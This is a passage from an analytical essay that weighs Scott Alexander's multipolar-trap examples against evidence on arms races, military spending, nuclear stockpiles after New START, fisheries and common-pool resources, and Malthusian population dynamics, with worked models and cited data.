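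Miller says that he is still adjusting the measure and does not want people to use it uncritically. He calls the date at which he ends a build-up "admittedly ad hoc". His threshold also misses slow races. Two rivals that each raised spending by 6% a year for ten years would end up spending 79% more but would not be counted among the 95. A confrontation begins with the first hostile event of any kind, so the 2,229 include many minor incidents, and one pair can account for dozens of them. Because he still counts by pairs, a world war appears many times among the 200. The usual significance tests treat every pair as independent, so they make all these results seem more certain than they are.

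### Races that prevented a dispute

All four counts sample only disputes. A government that arms heavily usually says it is doing so to deter its rival from starting one, and when deterrence works, there is no dispute to count. The counts therefore select on the outcome, because they include only cases in which deterrence failed.

Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals are in arms races and another 100 are not. Among the racing pairs, 10 have a dispute and 3 of those disputes become wars. Among the others, 50 have a dispute and 5 of those become wars. The racing pairs have fewer wars, but someone who looked only at the disputes would conclude that racing triples the danger, because 30% of the disputes between racing pairs become wars, against 10% of the rest.

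Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by first listing arms races among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute had followed. This let them test whether racing rivals had fewer disputes than other rivals, as deterrence predicts. They found that racing rivals had more disputes and more wars. Miller took most of his definition of a build-up from their article, but his table cannot test deterrence in the same way because his data set consists of confrontations.

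Their result makes it hard to argue that arms races usually keep the peace, but it does not show that the weapons cause the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by asking whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Rider, Findley and Diehl argued in 2011 that long rivalry produces both the races and the wars. Two states that have quarrelled over a border for forty years are likely to arm against each other and to fight, and they might have gone to war just as early with older weapons.

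Gibler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They compared rivals only with other rivals, and they used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into a war as separate steps. This accounts for the difference between rivals and states with no quarrel, but it accounts less well for differences between bitter and mild rivalries, or between the calm and tense years of the same rivalry. Governments also arm because they expect a war. For both reasons, the doubling or tripling of risk in the later counts probably overstates the effect of the weapons themselves.

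*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) is more reassuring, though it addresses a slightly different question. It combines data on military spending in 161 countries over 75 years with a list of armed conflicts that killed at least 25 people a year in battle. Benmelech and Monteiro found no sign that a rise in spending makes conflict more likely in the next two or three years. A 12% rise, the average size of a yearly change in either direction, went with a 2% lower chance of conflict ten years later, relative to the average chance. That would reduce the share of years spent in conflict from about 26% to 25.5%. They think the true effect is, if anything, more favourable, because countries raise spending when they expect a war, which makes spending look dangerous.

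Nearly all of that reduction came from civil conflicts, and in this part of the study spending had no discernible effect on wars between states. For pairs of countries, they found that an 11% rise in combined spending was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of conflict ten years later. But this held only if they included indirect conflict, such as one country helping the other's enemies, and they found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. The analysis of pairs also rests on only 61 conflicts. Spending did make wars deadlier, with a 12% rise associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year.

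The economists and the political scientists may both be right, because an ordinary budget increase is not an arms race. Most rises in military spending are modest, and many are aimed at rebels or at no particular enemy, while a mutual build-up of the kind Gibler and colleagues listed is rare and is associated with conflict. The economists' data also begin after the Second World War, so they leave out the races before 1914 and 1939, which contributed most to the bad reputation of arms races.

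### How far spending climbs

Nothing so far bears on Alexander's own complaint, because an arms race can waste a fortune without leading to war. The political scientist Samuel Huntington published a study of arms races in 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987) reprinted it to help members judge the nuclear race between the superpowers, and listed war, arms control and petering out as the possible endings. Alexander's principle suggests that neither side can risk stopping without an agreement.

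A model that Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, published in the 1930s shows what decides the matter. In it, a country's spending rises in reaction to its rival's spending and because of its own grievances, and falls because arms are expensive. For two similar countries that spend *x* and *y* per cent of their national income, the yearly changes are:

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

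change in *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, *a* is how strongly its own spending discourages further increases, and *g* is its grievance. If *a* is larger than *k*, both countries' spending settles at *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*). With the invented values *a* = 1, *k* = 0.6 and *g* = 1, two countries that start at 1% go to 1.6%, then 1.96%, then 2.18%, and level off at 2.5%. If *k* is 1.1 instead, they go from 1% to 2.1%, 3.3% and 4.6%, and keep rising until something outside the model stops them.

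In the example where spending levels off, neither country would spend more than 1% if it ignored the other, so the rivalry costs each of them 1.5% of its income every year it lasts, which is the waste Alexander describes. Critics who point to steady military budgets, as Mowshowitz does, have a good argument against a race to the bottom, in which rivals would keep raising spending until they had nothing left. But they have not shown that rivals avoid the milder trap of paying indefinitely for weapons that cancel each other out.

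World military spending has both risen and fallen. Benmelech and Monteiro describe a steady rise in inflation-adjusted spending from the 1950s to the late 1980s, partly because of the Cold War and partly because there were more countries. Spending then fell from the early 1990s until 2001. Conversable Economist's *snapshots of global defense spending* (2026) points to the same fall in a chart that begins in 1988, along with the recent rise in Europe. Governments made the cuts after the Soviet Union collapsed because, in Richardson's terms, the grievance had shrunk.

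Budgets are now rising again. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put world military spending at $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest it has ever recorded and the eleventh yearly rise in a row. Spending grew by 41% in real terms between 2016 and 2025. Much of that increase matched growth in the world economy, since military spending rose only from 2.2% to 2.5% of world GDP. That is still the highest share since 2009, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). The increase of 0.3 percentage points is equal to about $350 billion a year.

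Growth in world military spending slowed from 9.7% in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025, but only because American spending fell by 7.5%, mainly because there was no new military aid to Ukraine. Spending in the rest of the world grew by 9.2%. Among the 40 biggest spenders listed by SIPRI, military spending as a share of GDP rose between 2016 and 2025 in 27 countries, fell in 12, and stayed the same in China. The list somewhat overrepresents countries whose share rose, because a country that has just raised its budget is more likely to be on it. Of the 27, 18 are in Europe, where Russia's invasion of Ukraine has given governments a reason to arm that has little to do with competition for its own sake.

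Some of the world's best-known rivals, however, now spend a smaller share of GDP on their militaries. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, yet India's share fell from 2.5% in 2016 to 2.3% in 2025 and Pakistan's from 3.2% to 2.9%. Over the same period, Saudi Arabia's fell from 9.2% to 6.5% and Iran's from 2.8% to 2.1%. All but Iran spent more in real terms than in 2016, but their economies grew faster than their military spending.

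A falling or steady share of GDP is less comforting to neighbours, who care about a rival's missiles rather than the fraction of national income they cost. China has spent about 1.7% of GDP on its military throughout the decade, but because its economy grew, its spending rose by 62%. Japan's share has risen from 0.9% to 1.4%, its highest since 1958, and Taiwan's government has pledged to aim for 5% by 2030, up from 2.1% now. So an arms race may be under way in East Asia even though China's share has not risen.

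The loss that Alexander describes is easiest to see in countries at war. Russia spent 7.5% of GDP on its military in 2025, and 20% of all government spending, the most SIPRI has recorded for it. The civilian part of its unclassified social budget has shrunk steadily since 2022. Ukraine spent 40% of GDP on its military. This is hard to call a multipolar trap, though, because Russia chose to invade and Ukraine is spending to survive. Elsewhere the burden is lighter. Military spending averaged 6.9% of government budgets in 2025, slightly less than the year before.

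Rivals sometimes let their military spending fall. Germany did not spend 2% of GDP on its military in any year between 1990 and 2025, although the United States, its most powerful NATO ally, kept asking it to. In 2025, 9 of the 32 NATO members were still below 2%. Allies who leave others to pay for defense also have a collective action problem, but theirs lowers spending. Germany has now loosened its borrowing rules to pay for a larger army and has promised to reach 3.5% by 2029.

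Together, these figures are consistent with military spending that rises and falls with perceived threat and has not escalated without limit. Some of the money is surely waste in Alexander's sense, but nobody can say how much without knowing how dangerous each country's neighbours would be if it disarmed.

### Warheads after New START

The nuclear arms race escalated much further than most and then largely reversed. According to the chart website Voronoi, the Soviet stockpile peaked at over 40,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and the American one at more than 31,000 in the late 1960s. Russia now has about 4,300 and the United States about 3,700, a cut of almost 90% for each. Voronoi attributes the cuts to arms control agreements and the retirement of older warheads.

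The American nuclear stockpile peaked more than fifteen years before the Soviet one, which was still growing. This is only limited evidence against the idea that neither side dares to cut its stockpile first, because a few accurate missiles can replace many old bombs, and a government can shrink its stockpile without feeling less well armed.

The long decline in the number of nuclear warheads may be about to end. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 in January 2026. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, as Kristensen and Korda explain in *World nuclear forces* (2026). The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745, though some of that increase comes from a reassessment of what Russia already had. Dismantling is slowing,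 and Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. It had around 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, and has filled three large silo fields in the north with missiles. Yet even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of what Russia or the United States has stockpiled today. France's president has ordered an increase in warheads, and Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 to 260. Americans who support a bigger US arsenal cite China's new weapons, so at least some of the new demand is a reaction to a rival, as Richardson's model predicts.

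New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could each deploy until it expired in February 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) that the expiry left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

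The six months passed without a new agreement. According to an August article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that the two countries were not in dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. This is a Russian account, and Moscow has an interest in looking like the reasonable party.

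President Trump has said that Xi Jinping reacted very positively to the idea of a cap on the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. China has consistently refused to negotiate reductions, arguing that it has far fewer warheads than the other two countries. On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would force any country to comply.

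It is too early to say what the two governments will do without limits. SIPRI's latest warhead estimates date from January 2026, the month before New START ended. Later estimates will also be less certain, because Kristensen and Korda can no longer check them against the declarations of deployed forces that the treaty required from both sides.

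## Fisheries, forests and other shared resources

Fisheries are the best place to check Alexander's examples against something close to a full count, because biologists have estimated fish stocks for decades, whereas nobody can measure how much of a military budget is waste. Fisheries, like forests, pastures and underground water, are common-pool resources, which many people can use and which each use depletes.

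### Hardin's pasture

Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, gave the classic reason to expect the ruin of shared resources in his 1968 article. A herdsman who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps everything the cow earns, while all the herdsmen share the cost of the extra grazing. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding more cows, and the herds grow until the grass fails. Hardin used the pasture mainly to introduce an argument about human population. He thought people could escape ruin by dividing a resource into private property or by agreeing to let a government coerce them.

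Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) point out in *The Drama of the Commons* that this argument assumes the herdsmen care only about themselves and cannot talk, build trust or make binding agreements. It also assumes that anybody may bring cattle.

By 1990, critics had distinguished several arrangements that Hardin had grouped together under the word "commons". Under open access, nobody can keep anybody out. Under communal property, a known group holds the resource, excludes outsiders and makes rules for its own members. Private owners and states can hold resources too. Hardin's argument fits open access, but villages usually controlled who could graze animals on their pastures and how many. Hardin wrote in the 1990s that he should have called his subject the unmanaged commons.

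The confusion did practical harm. Many governments, especially in developing countries, accepted that a resource needs a single owner and took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries from the people who had been using them. According to Dietz and colleagues, the results were sometimes disastrous. The takeovers made it illegal for villagers to enforce their old rules, and governments often couldn't pay for guards, so in practice anyone could cut the state's forests. Alexander's King of the Lake would have the same problem if he could not tell whose filter was off.

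### How far an open fishery falls

In the 1950s, Gordon and Schaefer built the model of open access that fisheries managers still use. For example, an invented bay would hold 100,000 tonnes of fish if nobody fished there. A stock of *S* tonnes grows by 0.4 × *S* × (1 − *S*/100,000) tonnes a year, so growth peaks at 10,000 tonnes a year when the stock is half its full size. Each year, a boat catches a thousandth of the stock and costs as much to run as 30 tonnes of fish would sell for. The table shows the points where the yearly catch equals the yearly growth, which keeps the stock steady.

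| | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Total profit (in tonnes of fish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner who wants the most profit | 140 | 65,000 | 9,100 | 4,900 |
| The largest catch the bay can sustain | 200 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Open to all | 280 | 30,000 | 8,400 | 0 |
| Open to all, with boats that cost 10 tonnes to run | 360 | 10,000 | 3,600 | 0 |

New boats keep joining as long as each boat can catch more than the 30 tonnes it needs to cover its costs. They stop when the stock has dropped to 30,000 tonnes. By then, 280 boats together catch less than 140 did, and none makes a profit. This is a multipolar trap, but the fish do not disappear, because a thinner stock is more expensive to fish and new boats stop joining well before it reaches zero.

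The last row bears on Alexander's fear that technology will remove the restraints on competition. Cheaper boats make every owner better off for a while, but then more boats arrive and the fish stock settles at a third of its previous level. In this model, only the cost of fishing protects an open fishery, and engineers continually work to reduce that cost. The protection is even weaker for species that gather in dense schools, because they stay easy to catch when few are left.

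In 1998, Restrepo and colleagues calculated that fishing at three quarters of the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch would still bring in about 95% to 99% of that catch, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Use of reference points for stock status classification* (2026). A fleet that overfishes catches more at first, but within some years it has fewer fish and higher costs.

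The model simplifies the biology. Gordon himself noted that large broods of young fish do not seem to depend on large numbers of adults. If so, a heavily fished stock might replace itself better than the formula implies, at least for a while.

### Groups that govern themselves

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, largely for showing that many groups avoid the overuse that ruined the pasture in Hardin's example. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described how irrigators in Spain and the Philippines and mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan had run shared water, forests and pastures for generations without turning them over to private owners or the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter.

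Ostrom drew up eight design principles, which the lasting groups mostly followed and the failing ones mostly did not:

1. Clear limits on who may use the resource, and on where it begins and ends.
2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to what each user contributes.
3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people who live under them.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or who answer to the users.
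5. Penalties that start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. A government that lets the users organise.
8. In large systems, small groups nested inside bigger ones.

Elinor Ostrom counted only long-lived arrangements as successes. The youngest had lasted more than a hundred years and the oldest more than a thousand, so she was selecting on the outcome, as Alexander did. Unlike him, she also studied failures, such as the fishing grounds off Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir in Turkey, so she could look for what the successes had that the failures lacked. Her dozen or so well-documented cases refute the claim that users always ruin what they share, but they don't show whether the Swiss village of Törbel is typical or exceptional.

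In 2010, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás checked the principles against 91 studies by other researchers and judged the principles well supported. They also split three of them in two, for instance separating monitoring of the users from monitoring of the resource's condition.

The review covered 91 published studies, which are not a representative sample of the world's commons because people who research community management go where a community is managing something. If the fishers on some lake never organised and had emptied it of fish before any anthropologist arrived, the lake had little chance of getting into the review. The studies can therefore help explain why some organised groups last and others don't, but they can't be used to estimate how often groups organise in the first place. The ratings within each study may also be biased, because the same researcher often judges both how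 good a village's rules are and how well its forest is doing, and someone who admires the village may rate both too highly.

### Counting fish stocks

FAO has a much better sampling frame. Since the 1970s, it has tracked fish stocks, which are populations that managers treat as units. Its 2025 review classified 2,570 stocks, and World Fishing (2025) reported that 64.5% were within sustainable limits. The 2026 report covers 2,665 stocks, an estimated 70% of the global total, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The FAO report puts the sustainable share at 62.4%.

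| FAO publication | Stocks or groups of stocks | Within sustainable limits | Share of landings from such stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 report | 531 | 62.3% | 76.9% |
| 2025 review | 2,570 | 64.5% | 77.2% |
| 2026 report | 2,665 | 62.4% | 72.6% |

Most of the extra stocks come from splitting up old ones. FAO used to count European hake in the Mediterranean as a single stock and now counts twelve. Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO’s SOFIA Report 2026*, attributes part of the latest fall to changes in method and newly added stocks. The share rose 2.2 points when FAO moved to the longer list in 2025 and fell by about as much a year later, so we cannot tell from these three figures whether the oceans got better or worse over the period.

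The trend over fifty years is clearer. FAO estimated that about 10% of stocks were overfished in the early 1970s and 37.7% in 2021. Some of that increase was to be expected, because the series began with only 146 stocks and fleets had barely started fishing many of the world's grounds. Even so, the share almost quadrupled while engines, sonar and refrigeration improved, much as one would expect from the model of the bay.

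Fisheries look healthier when stocks are weighted by landings than when they are simply counted, because managers look after the big stocks better. But the weighting also hides failure, since a ruined fishery lands very little. In a group of ten bays like the one above, with six producing the largest sustainable catch and four open to cheap boats, four in ten are badly depleted, yet those four supply only 14,400 of the 74,400 tonnes landed, or 19%. A bay with no fish left would not affect the weighted figure at all. The count of stocks is therefore the better guide to how often competition ruins a fishery.

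The remaining 30% could be worse. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *How many fisheries are overfished, and what does that mean?* notes that poorer parts of Asia and Africa lack good data and probably have a lot of overfishing.

### Overfished does not mean collapsed

FAO calls a stock overfished when it falls below 80% of its target size, which is usually the size that gives the largest sustainable catch. If the stock's size is unknown, FAO looks at whether boats are fishing it too fast. The open bay with 30,000 tonnes is at 60% of its target, so it counts as overfished, yet it still produces 84% of the largest sustainable catch. Many real stocks have been overfished for decades and still support working fisheries.

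Collapse is a separate and much lower threshold. Definitions vary, but for one class of assessments, European scientists set the danger limit at 30% of the target, where the stock can produce only about half of its best yield. The bay with cheap boats, at 20%, would be below that limit. Definitions of "overfished" also vary. The United States typically calls a stock overfished only when it falls below half its target, as Sustainable Fisheries UW explains elsewhere, so an American list will look healthier than an FAO one.

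The label "overfished" also doesn't show whether a stock is growing or shrinking. A badly depleted stock that is recovering under strict limits stays "overfished" until it passes 80% of its target size, while a stock at its target size may be shrinking fast. The world's total wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026), so there has been no general collapse. But the total could stay steady even if fleets were using up one stock after another.

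The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, sets its threshold for a healthy stock closer to collapse. Its report *The sustainability of marine fish resources* counts a stock as healthy if it is large enough for the short-term risk of collapse to be small. Of 1,623 stocks in 31 countries, 62% were healthy in 2024 and 15% were not. Scientists could not determine the status of the other 23%. The unhealthy share is therefore between 15% and 38% of all these stocks, and 19% of those whose status is known.

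The OECD's sample of fish stocks leans towards good news. Australia reported 476 stocks and Brazil four, while China, India and Indonesia reported none. The OECD also cites evidence that assessments of overfished stocks tend to overestimate the number of fish. But its data follow some of the same stocks over time, which FAO's headline figures do not. Between 2019 and 2024, the data show 85 changes from unhealthy to healthy and 50 in the other direction. An unstoppable race to the bottom would not produce so many recoveries.

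Some stocks are depleted for reasons other than a race to catch the fish. Alexander's example, Canada's northern cod, collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. Foreign trawlers had fished it largely freely in the 1960s, which fits his account. But from 1977 Canada controlled most of the fishing ground and set yearly limits. Its scientists overestimated how many cod there were, and ministers were slow to cut the limits when warned. Warmer water or pollution can also push a stock below its target. FAO's 37.6% is therefore roughly an upper limit on the share of its assessed stocks that competition has driven below the target, though it would not count races that waste money on too many boats without depleting the fish.

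### Well-run seas and badly run ones

The global average covers very different regions. The 2025 figures come from World Fishing, and most of the 2026 figures come from the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026), which certifies seafood as sustainable and has an interest in showing that management works.

| Region | Sustainable stocks, 2025 review | Sustainable stocks, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
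| Antarctic | 100% | 100% |
| Northeast Pacific | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| Southwest Pacific | 85% | 86.8% |
| Eastern Central Atlantic | 47.4% | 47.1% |
| Mediterranean and Black Sea | 35.1% | 45.7% |

Fish stocks rarely recover as quickly as the last row suggests, so most of that jump probably reflects changes in what FAO counted. Some of the improvement is real, though. Fishing pressure in the Mediterranean and Black Sea has dropped by 30% since 2013, and the weight of fish in the water has risen by 15%. The Antarctic's perfect score is based on only 15 stocks, in a place where few boats go.

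Manuel Barange, who runs FAO's fisheries work, says in Robinet (2025), *‘Plenty of fish in the sea’?*, that "Management works." The United States is one of his better examples. Cooke (2026), in *Number of stocks on NOAA’s overfishing list drops to an all-time low*, reports that the number of American stocks currently being fished too fast has fallen from 23 to 15, out of 522. Grimm (2026), in *Charting the Course on Recreational Fishing Data*, gives the share of stocks free of overfishing as a record 96%. Since 15 is about 3% of 522, that percentage presumably excludes stocks whose status is unknown.

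The regional contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the well-managed regions are also mostly rich. They also tend to have cold seas, whereas fishers in warm seas often catch many species at once, which makes stocks hard to assess. The OECD warns against judging management by the state of fish stocks, since a depleted stock may already have a good recovery plan.

Tuna are a better test, because they swim through the waters of rich and poor countries alike and no single government can protect them. The countries that fish for them manage them jointly through regional organisations, with monitoring and compliance systems. FAO rated 87% of assessed tuna stocks sustainable in 2025 and just over 91% in 2026. Tuna boats also catch migratory sharks by accident, but the countries have no consistent system for managing sharks, and only 57% of assessed shark stocks are sustainable.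 Sharks breed slowly, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, dozens of competing governments have kept most tuna stocks in good shape without a single ruler, which is evidence against the claim that only such a ruler can end a race.

### Forests and pastures

No list like FAO's exists for forests or grazing land. The nearest substitute is a systematic review of how property arrangements affected forests, fisheries and rangelands in developing countries. The reviewers screened 34,984 titles published between 1990 and 2014 and found 103 usable articles, containing 374 comparisons. Of these, 55% were about forests, 31% fisheries and 14% rangelands. Only 26 had data from both before and after a change, and from places with and without it. After checking for quality, the reviewers kept 80.

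Most of those studies reported that any system of ownership was likely to do better than open access. The reviewers thought the evidence was too weak to rank state, private, community and mixed ownership against one another. Researchers had also measured success in so many ways that nobody could combine the results into an average effect. Good outcomes tended to be associated with monitoring and enforcement, clear and stable rights, and how heavily people used the resource.

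This supports the distinction that Hardin missed, but offers little support for the view that community ownership is special. Like the 91 studies of Ostrom's principles, the 80 are a sample of what researchers have studied. The reviewers excluded studies that did not describe who held which rights, so a place where no one had clear rights would appear mostly as a comparison for somewhere better.

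Larger comparisons of community forests also suggest that enforcement matters. In 2005, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom compared 178 groups of forest users and found that forests were in better condition where the group regularly checked on its members and punished those who broke the rules, whether or not it was close-knit, formally organised or heavily dependent on the forest. In 2008, Chhatre and Agrawal found that forests in nine countries were more likely to be growing back where local enforcement was stronger. The condition of a forest could also affect enforcement, because a group has little reason to guard a forest it has already stripped.

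### What makes a filter worth running

Alexander's lake helps explain why monitoring appears so often. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 a month. If a court fines offenders, he will keep the filter running once his chance of getting caught in a given month, multiplied by the fine, exceeds $299.

| Chance of getting caught each month | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $299 |
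| 50% | $598 |
| 10% | $2,990 |
| 1% | $29,900 |

A huge fine can make up for rare inspections only if the offender can pay it. If a court can take only what he earns in the month he is caught, a lone polluter can lose at most $999, so his chance of getting caught has to be above 29.9% to deter him. That means checking every farm about one month in three.

Deterrence gets harder as the lake gets dirtier. When 500 farms pollute, each earns only $500, and the chance of getting caught has to be nearly 60% to deter them. Once more than 700 pollute, each earns less than $300, and even certain detection would not deter them. The same inspectors and court can therefore keep a lake clean but fail to clean up a dirty one. That may be part of why regions with healthy stocks tend to stay healthy while others fail to recover, although real courts can also seize boats and revoke licences.

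Inspections also have to be paid for. If one costs $300 and each farm has a 30% chance of a visit every month, the average monthly cost is $90 a farm, far less than the $700 each farm earns when everyone uses a filter. But if every sum except the cost of an inspection were a tenth as large, full cooperation would be worth $70 a farm and policing it would still cost $90, so the owners would be better off letting the lake get polluted.

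Barange describes the same problem in fisheries. He told Mongabay that countries invest in managing tuna because tuna is lucrative, while managing a low-value stock such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". He has also said that some regions cannot afford the monitoring, the science or the institutions. The success of tuna management may therefore not generalise to less valuable stocks or poorer regions.

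Monitoring took Ostrom's villages little effort or money. In the Spanish irrigation systems, a farmer waiting for his turn at the water stands near the one using it and has a strong reason to notice if he takes too long. In Törbel, the official who fined people for sending too many cows to the pasture could keep half of the money. Because detection was so likely, fines could be modest. An owner on Alexander's lake with a 90% chance of getting caught would be deterred by a fine of $333.

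Ostrom's fifth principle is still hard to explain by comparing fines with gains, because a first fine is often much smaller than what the offender gained. She argued that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe others do, so catching a cheat matters mainly because it reassures everybody else. Reassurance would achieve nothing on the lake, where switching off a filter is profitable whatever the others do. If small fines work in real villages, people there must also care about their neighbours' good opinion, about being fair, or about staying in a group that can expel them.

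For small fisheries, Wyke quotes Barange as calling for cheaper approaches, including co-management, in which fishers and governments share the work. Monitoring by fishers who are already on the water costs much less than using a patrol boat.

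## The Malthusian trap

In the open-bay model, boats keep arriving until each one barely covers its costs. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that human populations grow in much the same way, until the land can barely support them. This Malthusian trap is Alexander's most ambitious example, because many economic historians believe it held nearly everyone on Earth until about two hundred years ago.

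### Malthus's mechanism

The Montreal Review's *Malthus Dismal Theorem* reprints Malthus's two starting assumptions, that people need food and that "the passion between the sexes" will stay about as strong as it is. Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) and that the land's output cannot keep up.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, turned this into a small model. *L* workers share a fixed amount of land, *X*, and *A* stands for their technology, including how well they farm. Income per worker is

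*y* = (*AX* ÷ *L*)ᵅ

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ, so each adult raises γ*y* ÷ ρ surviving children. The model gives every child a single parent, so the population holds steady when that number is one, which happens when *y* = ρ ÷ γ. Technology does not appear in this last formula. In the long run, it changes how many people there are and leaves their income alone.

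Suppose that α is 0.5, that population and income both start at 100, and that an invention doubles *A*.

| | Population | Income per worker | Surviving children per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Just after it | 100 | 141 | 1.41 |
| One generation later | 141 | 119 | 1.19 |
| Two | 168 | 109 | 1.09 |
| Three | 183 | 104 | 1.04 |
| In the long run | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |

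The result holds only if richer people raise more surviving children and land is scarce enough that each extra worker adds less output than the last. Economists call the income at which the population holds steady "subsistence", but that income can be fairly comfortable if children are expensive or couples marry late.

### What the rats add

Alexander's rats breed until their island can feed no more of them, and up to this point the story only repeats Malthus's argument. Then the rats that spend their time foraging outbreed those that make art. Alexander thinks that a sect would also die out if it stopped at two children per couple, or ate fewer nuts so that the island would not run out, but that a sect of cannibals might do well.

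Nothing in Malthus's mechanism makes anyone give up art. Every family in the model behaves alike, and income returns to the same level however parents spend their free time. Alexander adds that people with some ways of life have more children than others, and that children keep the way of life they were born into.

The second addition matters a lot. If foragers start as 1% of the rats and leave 5% more surviving offspring than artists in each generation, they become half the population after 94 generations and 99% after 188. For humans, at 25 years a generation, 188 generations would take about 4,700 years. But if just one forager's child in twenty took up art, the foragers' advantage would disappear, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1.

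Economists have noticed the gap between the two claims. Wu (2015) argues in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* that Malthus's mechanism cannot by itself explain why living standards stagnated. More food leads to more people, but more luxuries need not, so people would have kept getting better off if luxury production had improved faster than farming. Dutta, Levine and colleagues (2018) likewise extend the usual model in *Entertaining Malthus* with a second good that people enjoy without having more children as a result.

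Wu attributes the stagnation of living standards to selection between groups, which works through migration that runs more in one direction than the other. He proves that a tiny bias in migration can cancel a strong tendency to grow. His theory is the closest in economics to Alexander's example of the rats, but the proof shows only that selection could have caused the stagnation.

Rival groups that live off the same land do not always wipe each other out. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2022) models two populations of hunter-gatherers, the larger of which occupies more land. If a group ten times as large holds only about three times as much land, the smaller group has about three times as much land per person, so its numbers recover and both populations survive indefinitely. One population can drive the other to extinction when land is divided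 exactly in proportion to numbers.

José Luis Ricón adds on Nintil that the rats could agree to limit what they eat and punish cheats, or split the island into private plots, so that a sect with few children could live comfortably on its own land. He concedes that private plots work only if the other rats respect the boundaries.

### Did income really stagnate?

Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the number of years since people in each country took up farming as a stand-in for technology, because early farmers had a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. If Malthus was right, an earlier start to farming and better land should have raised population density but not income. For the countries with income figures, the table gives the percentage change in population density and income that went with a 1% increase in years since farming began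 or in land quality.

| Year | Countries | Longer farming history: density | Longer farming history: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | +1.01 | +0.11 | +0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | +0.83 | +0.07 | +0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | +1.34 | +0.16 | +0.58 | +0.04 |

As Malthus's theory predicts, all the effects on density are statistically significant and none of the effects on income are. But the income estimates are imprecise because there are so few countries. In 1500, a country that had been farming for twice as long as another would have been about two and a half times as densely populated, and the data are also consistent with it having been a third richer.

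The figures are less reliable than they look in the table. Ashraf and Galor took their population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. McEvedy and Jones admitted that they had no basis for estimating north-west Africa's population before the nineteenth century, yet they printed figures for it going back two thousand years. Elsewhere they seem to have estimated population from the kind of economy they thought a place had, which builds in some of the link that Ashraf and Galor were testing. Ashraf and Galor also worried that Angus Maddison, who compiled the income figures, might have filled gaps by assuming that Malthus was right. Maddison said he had not, and Ashraf and Galor's results held up under several checks.

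England has much better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) tracks English wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and later plagues halved the population, and real wages rose steeply. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800.

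The wage swings fit Malthus's theory well. But the theory also holds that population growth cancels out the gains from new technology, and England before 1600 is a poor test of that claim because it had hardly any such gains.

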